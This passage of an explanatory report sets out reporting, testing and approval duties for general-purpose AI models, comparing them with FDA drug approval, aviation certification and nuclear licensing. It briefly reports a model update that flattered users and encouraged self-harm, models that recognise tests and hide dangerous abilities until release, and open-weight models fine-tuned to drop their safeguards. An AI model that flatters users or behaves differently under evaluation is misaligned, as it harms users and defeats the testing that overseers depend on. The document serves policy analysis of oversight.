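# Reporting, testing and approval duties for general-purpose AI models, from training to downstream use

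## The three stages and the kinds of duty

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The same model may draft a hospital's discharge letters, read loan files for a bank and write software. It acquires these abilities in training, from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and developers do not program them one by one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and only a few companies attempt it.

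These companies are the developers (the EU's AI Act says "providers"). Governments have begun to require them to tell an authority about a model, write reports and run tests. Some proposals would also make them wait for permission before going on. Each duty has to apply at some point in the model's life, which has three stages. The design stage covers everything before outsiders can use the model. The release stage is when outsiders can first use it. In the diffusion stage, other companies build on the model and people use it.

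### From planning to everyday use

To build a new language model, a developer first decides how large it will be and how many chips it needs, then collects and filters the data. In pre-training, the developer runs a very large number of text samples through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the model's parameters, or weights) to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining. In post-training, the developer refines the base model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, says that models learn through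 reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

Once the developer has a working model, its own staff are often the first to use it. This internal use still belongs to the design stage, even though the model may be nearly finished. The *International AI Safety Report* singles out internally deployed systems as an area where the public and policymakers know especially little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, and on how well staff oversee the AI agents working on its systems.

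During the design stage a developer can change nearly everything, including whether to train the model at all. The choices that are hardest to undo are also made early. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has absorbed it, and that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its data filter failed. The developer may then have to train the model again from scratch. It is therefore easiest for a regulator to ask for different data before training begins, which is impossible if the regulator first hears of the model when it is finished.

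EU law calls release "placing on the market". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include access over the internet, direct downloads and physical copies, whether paid or free. Customers usually get a system, meaning one or more models plus other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. Just before release, the developer can still retrain parts of the model, strengthen the filters, limit access to a few partners or delay the release, but changing what the model learned in pre-training is expensive by then.

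Other companies then build on the model. For example, a software firm connects it to patient records so that it can draft letters for a hospital's doctors. A bank fine-tunes it on old loan decisions, which makes the bank a downstream modifier, a company that changes someone else's model. A third company builds a coding tool that lets the model run commands on a programmer's computer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes such firms as a large and growing part of the industry, some specialising in finance, healthcare or cybersecurity and others making more general tools. These firms can change the model's instructions, the data it is connected to and how much humans check its output. Whether the original developer can still change anything depends on how it released the model.

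### Hosted and open-weight release

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send their requests there. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, tighten a filter quickly or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the previous version after outside evaluation found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

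Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but every existing copy would have kept working. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter that comes with it and fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. People have already made thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled in this way.

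The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what happens to the copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests watermarking outputs, using fingerprints to link modified models to their source, and inferring misuse from that of comparable hosted models, but concedes that these methods do not fully replace direct monitoring. Open release also has benefits. Researchers outside the companies can examine how an open-weight model works, and after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, independent groups did safety research on it that a hosted model would not have allowed.

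The contrast is not absolute. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that many forms of access lie between internal use and a full open release. A rival can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training a smaller "student" model on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. Even so, an authority that acts after release can take a dangerous hosted model off the market. With an open-weight model, it can fine the developer and stop further downloads from the official source, but it cannot recover the copies already downloaded. Legal protection against an open-weight model therefore has to come mostly from duties in the design stage.

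### Kinds of duty

The table lists duties from weakest to strongest, according to how much control they take away from the developer. Several examples come from the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Document the model and produce the file on request | Under the EU AI Act, developers keep technical documentation up to date for each model on the market |
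| Notification | Tell an authority something, without waiting for its consent | A developer tells the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold |
| Model report | Give a regulator or the public a document on one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards | California's SB 53 makes developers publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it |
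| Required testing | Run evaluations of the model | The EU AI Act requires evaluations of models with systemic risk |
| Outside verification | Let an independent body check the model or the company's safety practices | Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company, so far by its own choice |
| Approval | Wait for an authority's consent before the next step | A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it |
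| Suspension or withdrawal | Stop offering the model when an authority demands it | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

An incident report is a notification that a developer must submit within a fixed time after a specified harm or dangerous event.

The biggest step on this scale is approval. Under the first five duties, the developer can release the model when it likes, even if the regulator has read the file and is alarmed. Under approval, the developer cannot release the model until the authority agrees. Whether suspension belongs above approval is debatable. A power to suspend covers models already in use, which approval alone does not, but the authority must notice a problem and act on it, while under approval the developer must start the process.

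Both weak and strong duties can apply at different stages. Notification can be required before training or after an accident, and approval can be required for training as well as for sale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name computing thresholds. All four would prohibit training above a set level, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations. Three also set a lower level, at 10^22 or 10^25, above which training would need a licence or monitoring.

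Testing duties, in the middle of the scale, are also weaker than they look, because their value depends on how good the tests are. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how a model performs or what risks it poses in real use. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release.

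### Training compute as a trigger

A law that applies to the most capable models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even deployed it. Governments have therefore used training compute as a proxy for capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives several reasons for using it. There are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, developers can estimate it in advance, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. A high threshold also exempts small developers.

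For a standard language model, the Commission's guidelines give a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the algorithm works out how to correct the model. The shortcut suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

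The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This model falls below the line. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens lands above it, although it has seen a third less text:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would take about 28 days to train the second model. A company has to book that many machines well ahead, so the Commission expects developers to make the estimate before the large pre-training run starts.

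Both examples are close enough to the threshold for the counting rules to matter. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent either way, so the true figure for the second model could be as low as 8.4 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. The first could cross it with no change to its pre-training if the developer used another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning and other post-training, because the EU total includes those too. The total also includes the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "teacher" model in distillation. A small student model may therefore inherit much of the ability of a very large one, while only the student's own operations are counted.

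Existing regimes rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of verifying them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Better algorithms also make models more capable for the same amount of training compute. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fall below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several US laws, so it is doubtful that this threshold still catches frontier models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Developers can also improve performance by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which the thresholds don't account for, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). That paper concludes, much as the California report does, that training compute works as a first screen. This seems right, because a regulator can use the figure to decide which developers to question, but not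 to judge how dangerous a model is in a particular hospital.

### Who knows the model and who knows its use

No company in the chain from developer to user has complete information about a model and its use, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026). The developer knows the model's limitations and typical failures but not how people will use it. The user, such as a bank, knows exactly what it wants from the model and the consequences of a mistake, but may never hear of weaknesses that the developer found long before. The firms in between adapt the model, and they often have fewer people and less technical skill than the developer. A regulator would face this problem even if it could impose every duty in the table, and no threshold addresses it.

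Some of this is due to secrecy, which a law can help address. Reed and colleagues say commercial confidentiality is probably why companies don't share what they know about risks. The EU AI Act requires developers to give documentation to the companies that build on their models. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which examines hiring software, argues that the Act requires too little information and notes that it leaves some of the rest to written agreements between the companies. A small software firm has little leverage in negotiating these agreements.

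Other gaps would remain even if every company disclosed everything it knew. A company may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when the model, the added software and the user's own data are combined. Suppose the hospital's system leaves a drug allergy out of a discharge letter. The cause might be a weakness of the model, the software firm's instructions to it, or an oddity in how that hospital stores its records. The developer could not have tested for the combination, since it had never seen the records. The doctor who catches the omission cannot tell which of the three was at fault, and the developer will not learn of it unless someone passes the report on to it.

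Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user, such as the bank, primarily responsible, but extend the regulator's authority to the developer and the firms in between, according to what each knows and can control. Such duties are easier to write into a statute for a product with one purpose. The maker of a drug for high blood pressure can test it on people who have the condition, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has to describe its risks before anyone has decided what the model is for.

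## Drugs and medical devices, and the proposal to regulate AI models like them

People who want AI developers to seek permission before releasing a model usually point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs and high-risk medical devices. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes growing calls in early 2023 for scrutiny before release. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that models able to create security vulnerabilities should be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Five months later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for the same kind of approval system, as Shibu (2026) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*.

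Few of these calls specify which parts of the FDA's regime would apply to AI models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper by Stein and Dunlop, goes through the parts one at a time.

### From the first human trial to the pharmacy

A company first studies a new drug in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application with the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, gives several grounds for a hold, such as unreasonable risk to participants or too little information about the trial's dangers, and describes holds as rare.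 The agency can also halt a trial that is already running. The FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* explains that the company must deal with the problem before the agency removes the hold.

This checkpoint lies somewhere between notification and approval. The company has to wait, but silence from the regulator counts as consent.

Human trials normally run in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, over several months. They raise the dose, record side effects and study how the body processes the drug. Phase 2 takes up to two years and involves up to several hundred patients. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* describes its purpose as evaluating the drug's effectiveness "for a particular indication", meaning a named disease or condition. Phase 3 lasts one to four years, with 300 to 3,000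 patients. It is large enough to reveal some rarer side effects and let the FDA judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Before a trial starts, the company and the FDA agree on its endpoints, the outcomes by which they will judge the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of a heart stent, whose endpoint could be a percentage reduction in major cardiac events. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. According to the FDA, about 70 per cent move on from Phase 1, 33 per cent from Phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent from Phase 3. Multiplied together, these rates mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs pass all three phases.

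A company whose drug gets this far, normally after two large controlled trials, submits a new drug application containing all the animal and human data. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It aims to act on at least 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months, and aims for six months on priority drugs. Staff check the data, sometimes inspect the company's records and sites, and may consult an advisory committee of scientists, patients and industry representatives. They then approve the drug or ask for more evidence. If the review runs late, the company still cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

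The burden of proof is on the company throughout to show that its drug is safe and effective, and the FDA does not have to show that it is dangerous. A law of 1906 let the government act only against drugs already on sale. In 1937 a medicine made with an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required review before sale. Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the burden of proof gives companies a reason to educate the agency about their technology. An AI developer that can release a model without first convincing a regulator has much less reason to educate one.

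After approval, companies must report adverse events, meaning harm that patients suffer while taking the drug. The FDA can require a new warning on the label, order further studies (often called Phase 4) or take the drug off the market, but it has less leverage over companies than it had before approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. A company that already has approval has little to gain from finishing an expensive trial that might show a problem. The same could happen under AI rules that allow a model to be released early in exchange for promises of later testing.

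### Two routes for devices, and plans for updates

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III includes devices that keep patients alive or enter the body, and software that guides critical clinical decisions. Only about 2 per cent of medical software falls into this class. Class III devices need full premarket approval, for which the company must provide its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the hypothetical example of software that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to draw blood. The maker agrees a protocol with the FDA, then tests the software on 50 patients at each of 15 facilities, aiming for 98 per cent accuracy.

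Many other devices reach the market through clearance, known as 510(k) after a section of the statute. The company compares its device with a similar one already on the market, the "predicate", and can avoid most of the work of a full application, which saves time when little has changed. But reviews of this route have found "predicate creep", in which each device closely resembles the one before it, but after several generations the newest may have a quite different use from the one the FDA first approved.

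AI developers also tend to build each model on the last, so a comparison rule would appeal to them, and the EU's 2025 code of practice has one for a "similarly safe or safer model". Predicate creep would be a greater danger with general-purpose models than with medical devices, because the models have no single task on which to compare them, as blood-drawing devices do. Two models may score alike on every test the developer ran and still differ on a task that nobody thought to include.

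Software also changes after it goes on sale, and a full review of every update would be slow. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make. Once the agency has agreed to the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but it needs fresh approval for a new use. Under such a plan, the maker of the blood-drawing software might retrain it on images of more patients' arms, but could not start selling it to detect skin cancer.

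Change plans look well suited to AI models, which developers update often. But these plans allow only changes that stay within the approved use, and an update to a general-purpose model can add an ability without anyone choosing a new use. A regulator would have to define the limit differently, for instance by requiring a new review when the model does much better on a test of hacking skill.

### *Safe before sale*, gate by gate

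The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts from industry, universities, think tanks and government for its paper. It finds that foundation models, its term for general-purpose AI models, are at least as complex as Class III devices and more novel, and that their risks may be just as severe. It takes from the FDA the rule that an approval gate should come late enough for the regulator to identify a risk, but before the risk has spread out of control.

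| Point in the model's life | What the FDA does | What the paper proposes for AI | Power to stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | Gives early advice and requires quality records | Developers notify the regulator of large training runs and document the model and its data | None |
| Testing before release | Agrees protocols and endpoints for trials | Outside auditors test the model, and small groups try it under supervision | None at this point, but the results go into the application for release |
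| Release | Approves or refuses the product | A regulator approves or refuses the model | Yes |
| High-risk use | Requires extra approval for off-the-shelf software in critical settings | The sector's own regulator approves the use | Yes |
| After release | Collects adverse-event reports, inspects, recalls | Companies report incidents and near misses, and the regulator can inspect | The regulator can have a model restricted, suspended or retired |

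The proposal adapts to general-purpose models mainly by dividing approval between release and use. The model's regulator would handle risks that are the same everywhere and could spread widely, while each sector's regulator would handle risks that depend on the setting. If a power company wanted to use an approved model to help run the grid, it would still need the energy regulator's consent, but the application would be easier because the model had already passed one review.

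The paper is less definite about what a developer would have to prove at release. There were no agreed standards for safe development, so the institute suggests that regulators begin with light requirements and exploratory evidence, then set firm thresholds as testing improves. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar order for frontier AI regulation in general. Regulators would start with broad principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure, and supervise companies closely. It argues that regulators are better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed instructions for it, at least while safety practices are new.

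Working without a fixed standard is sensible for supervision but awkward for a veto, because it gives a regulator that can refuse a model a great deal of discretion. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies that the government dislikes, and that this is a particular danger with a product people use to express themselves. Publishing a list of tests would reduce that danger, but developers would then know exactly which tests to prepare for.

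*Safe before sale* also lists weaknesses of the FDA that an AI regulator might inherit. A multi-stage trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. The agency sometimes depends on industry for expertise, and about a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. The paper recommends that developers pay compulsory fees to fund the AI regulator, which would help it hire its own experts. Similar fees from drug and device companies cover about half of the FDA's budget of roughly $8 billion. The regulator's experts would have little to work with if the most advanced models could be studied only inside the companies, so the paper also recommends a legal right of access.

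### What approval needs in order to work

Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation, and Carson Ezell ask what must be true of an industry before approval can work in it. By approval they mean a regime in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to allow or refuse the next step. The power to require tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. Drug companies also make most of their profit from new products, so they want a good reputation with the agency that will judge the next one. This incentive would probably work on AI developers too, since they depend on a steady supply of new models.

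The regulator needs a clearly defined product. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients. An AI model changes when a bank fine-tunes it or a software firm connects it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell ask which of these changes should create a new product that needs its own approval. If a modified model gives dangerous advice, the regulator also may not know whether the original and its thousands of other versions have the same fault.

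Approval also depends on credible experiments. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and they know how to detect it, how to estimate its probability and what it does to patients. With AI, researchers may be able to name a harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be harms that nobody has imagined. Developers use "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that supervisors ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

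AI development is also harder for a regulator to observe than drug development. Drugs are hard to develop in secret because trials take place in clinics, under a registered application, and insurers pay only for recognised treatments. AI developers do much of their testing in private and have reasons not to disclose the results. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no comparable workforce monitors AI companies. They suggest that data centre operators might notice a very large training run, but laboratories in countries with weaker rules could escape this check.

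Unlike a drug that is shelved after failing its trials, an unreleased AI model can still cause harm, because someone might steal it and its developer may already be using it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run, or for running the data centre that stores the model. *Safe before sale* proposes requiring approval before release, which is too late to address these dangers. The duties it proposes for the training period would give the regulator information but no power to refuse approval.

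Finally, the regulator must be able to refuse approval in practice. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* argues that the White House plan Hassett had compared to drug approval failed on this point. A leaked draft assigned classified evaluations of frontier models to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, and the administration then postponed the order. The FDA, by contrast, cannot drop its approval rules just because they inconvenience drug companies. The Cato Institute's complaint comes from the opposite direction, but both concern a regulator too close to the politicians in power. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders and published reasons for its decisions would partly address both complaints.

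Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They still think approval is possible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and lighter duties such as registration and reporting could teach AI regulators what to test for. They also acknowledge that waiting has a flaw, because a regulator cannot count on learning about the worst AI risks from disasters. The disasters that led to the FDA's powers killed or injured thousands of people at most in the United States, and the country could recover and pass a law.

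### A product with no named use

Most of a drug's path to approval depends on the condition the company says the drug will treat. That condition determines who takes part in the later trials, what counts as success and how much harm is acceptable. Patients accept nausea and hair loss from a cancer drug that they would refuse from a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no such specified use. One wrong answer in a hundred might be fine when the model suggests newsletter titles but intolerable when it lists a patient's allergies. The developer did not have to choose between these uses, so a regulator has no single error rate to approve.

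The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts much of this. It says the FDA mostly assesses products in narrow contexts, and that some risks, such as different effects on different groups of people, may appear only once the intended use is clear. For a technology with many possible uses, such as gene editing, the FDA makes developers specify the uses and allows human trials for only a few. A regulator could likewise approve an AI model for a list of uses, but the list would be either very long or so short that the model lost most of its value.

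One reply is that drugs are also used for purposes other than the named one, since a doctor may prescribe a drug already on the market for a different condition (off-label prescribing). The Code of Federal Regulations expressly excludes this practice from its rules for trials. The FDA therefore already approves products without controlling everything people do with them, and an AI regulator could do the same.

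Off-label prescribing is only partly comparable to the use of general-purpose AI models. An off-label drug has passed trials for at least one condition, so doctors know much about its dose and side effects. If the company wants to add the new condition to the label, it must run trials under the usual application. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that licensed prescribers and the threat of lawsuits govern how people use drugs after approval. Similar institutions for AI are at an early stage. Every use of a general-purpose model is off-label, and often no licensed professional is involved.

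Phase 1 trials offer a better parallel. Researchers use them to learn what a drug does to the human body, and many drugs can be tested this way in people who don't have the disease. A regulator could likewise test a model for dangers that do not depend on the customer, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The regulator would assess its use for discharge letters or loan decisions only when a hospital or a bank applied to use it. This is close to the two gates in *Safe before sale*. Hassett's 2026 version was narrower still, since it concerned models that create security vulnerabilities. The MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill that would require approval before advanced models are released, has revived the idea of a gate at release.

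Testing for specific dangers partly makes up for a model's lack of a defined use. The regulator will still miss dangers that are not on its list, and it must decide how much danger is too much. The FDA can approve a toxic drug if the drug saves enough lives. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help criminals break into systems and help companies repair them, so a regulator that considered only the danger might refuse a model that would make most networks safer. To weigh the danger against the benefit, the regulator would need some estimate of how people will use the model, which it lacks when the model has no defined use.

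The harm from delay is hard to estimate for the same reason. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, gives the example of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and argues that requiring approval for AI would cause similar losses across the whole economy.

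The argument has some force, because a delay keeps a model from every user at once. But the propranolol example is weaker than it looks. American doctors could prescribe the drug off-label for blood pressure after 1968, so patients did not have to wait for the second approval. The FDA's caution has also saved lives, as when it refused to approve thalidomide, which caused deformities in an estimated 20,000 children worldwide. Clinical trials take up most of the years before a drug's approval. A six-week review of an AI model would cause far less harm through delay than a six-year one, so the likely harm depends on which tests the regulator demands.

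Even a system with both gates would leave much ordinary use unexamined. Suppose someone asks a general chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model may have passed its tests on pathogens and hacking, but no hospital or software firm has applied to use it for medical advice, so no health regulator has checked how often it gets the answer wrong.

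## Aircraft, nuclear reactors and industrial chemicals

Outside medicine, three long-established regimes deal with problems that AI regulators would also face. Aircraft makers know far more about their designs than the government does, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets company staff do much of the checking. Nuclear reactor operators keep altering plants that already have a licence. Chemical makers sell substances that end up in thousands of products they never see. The rules for these industries do not mention AI, so the parallels are inferences, except those credited to researchers.

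### Aircraft: the design, the factory and each machine

Before a new airliner carries passengers, the FAA approves its design, its factory and the individual aircraft. A type certificate covers the design and shows that it meets standards for airworthiness, noise, fuel venting and exhaust, according to FAA guidance written for drones. A production certificate covers the factory. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency audits the company's quality system and then lets it make copies of the approved design. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which a company with a production certificate can obtain "without further showing". The FAA's *How it Works* describes a seven-phase process for the design and factory approvals, in which the agency tells the company which standards it must meet.

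Separate approvals catch different mistakes. A review of an aircraft's design, for example, cannot find errors made while building it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place.

For AI, the type certificate would correspond to approval of the trained model, and the airworthiness certificate to a check on each finished system, such as the hospital's letter-writing software. The factory approval has less of a counterpart, because every copy of a model's weights is identical and doesn't need its own inspection. An audit of the developer's testing and security would still be useful, because the same practices will produce its next model. Exact copying also means that a flaw in the weights reaches every customer on the first day,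 while airlines receive a new type of aircraft gradually.

Carpenter and Ezell ask which changes to an AI model should need their own approval. Under aviation law, a company that makes a major change to someone else's aircraft, such as by turning a passenger jet into a freighter, applies for a supplemental type certificate. The FAA then reviews the change and its effects on the rest of the aircraft. A bank that fine-tunes a model could likewise be responsible for its own change, but the effects would be harder to review. Engineers can work out how a cargo door affects the structure around it, but nobody can reliably predict which other abilities or safeguards will change when fine-tuning adjusts many parameters at once. The regulator might therefore have to repeat most of the original tests.

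### When company staff act for the regulator

The FAA lacks the resources for all its tasks and has practical reasons to rely on private experts, according to Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a law firm's overview. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) replaced earlier delegation schemes with a single programme and widened the range of tasks that companies could take on. Under the rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company applies by describing the functions it wants and its structure, and by submitting a procedures manual. Members of its unit then make official findings on the FAA's behalf, while the company still pays them. The FAA's *General ACODA Briefing* says the agency has since extended delegation to the certification of airmen to handle a growing workload.

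Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

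The FAA had delegated much of the checking of MCAS to Boeing, and its own staff understood the system poorly. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development. Two Boeing pilots deceived the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements, so those officials did not know about the change, as the company admitted in 2021. Boeing had assumed that a crew would react to a false activation within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this result, but none of them told the agency, and no rule required them to.

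Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it in certifying airliners, and give them advisers from its own staff.
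- Company managers face penalties for interfering with these employees.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The Act also required an outside review of Boeing. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, the agency appointed a panel in January 2023 that included people from NASA, labour unions, airlines and other manufacturers. The panel's report of February 2024 described a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its unit to give managers fewer chances to retaliate against its staff, but the panel thought they could still do so through pay and layoff rankings. Three years after the reform, the employees still had a conflict of interest, though a smaller one.

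An AI regulator would be under the same pressure to delegate. In their recommendations for frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. All three were true of Boeing and the FAA. Some US bills would instead have licensed independent verifiers do the checking. These verifiers would not be on the developer's payroll, but they would still depend on fees from clients. The duty to disclose is probably the most useful part of the 2020 Act for AI, since it applies whoever does the checking. Under a similar duty, an AI developer would have to report an alarming test result even if no official had asked for that test.

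Delegation is riskier for AI in one respect. Boeing's staff checked designs against the FAA's published airworthiness standards. Without comparable standards for AI models, a developer's staff would judge the model against criteria their own employer wrote.

Aircraft engineers can also calculate risks in a way that AI developers cannot. FAA guidance accepts a catastrophic failure only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No company could demonstrate such a rate with test flights, so engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If an aircraft has two and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

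10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

That is once in 10 billion hours. MCAS did not have this protection. AI developers have no failure rates for the parts of a neural network. A second copy of the model is also a poor backup, because it tends to make the same mistake as the first.

### Reactors: permission to build, then to operate

Most US nuclear reactors needed two approvals from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains that a company first applies for a construction permit, with a safety analysis that covers the design, the site and hypothetical accidents. The NRC must hold a public hearing before it grants the permit. Elsewhere, the NRC says that the permit allows the company to build the plant but not to run it. To get an operating licence, the company submits a final safety analysis report with the finished design and emergency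 procedures.

Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence. Before construction begins, the licence specifies the inspections and tests the company must carry out and the results it must achieve. The NRC lets the plant operate only after verifying those results.

Carpenter and Ezell's idea of requiring approval before a large training run would be the AI counterpart of a construction permit. Regulators could borrow from the combined licence to add a later approval step without a second full review. The developer and regulator would agree on the tests and pass marks before training, so that the developer could not lower a pass mark after seeing the model's score. The regulator would check the results after training.

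Engineers can calculate how a reactor core will behave before construction starts, but before training, a developer can only forecast what a model will be able to do. An unfinished reactor also poses no nuclear danger, because it has no fuel, whereas a model can do harm before it is released. A model's equivalent of an operating licence would therefore have to come before internal use, which is earlier than most proposals for AI approval would require it.

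The United States is relaxing its reactor rules under a 2025 executive order. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes letting construction begin, under conditions, as soon as the agency accepts an application for review. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, describes a rule finalised in October that lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors. An independent committee of experts used to review every application to build or operate a reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC is now focusing the committee's reviews on new designs and other safety-significant issues. The NRC justifies its proposals partly by decades of experience with reactors, and no AI regulator has comparable experience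 to justify a lighter review.

### Reports within hours

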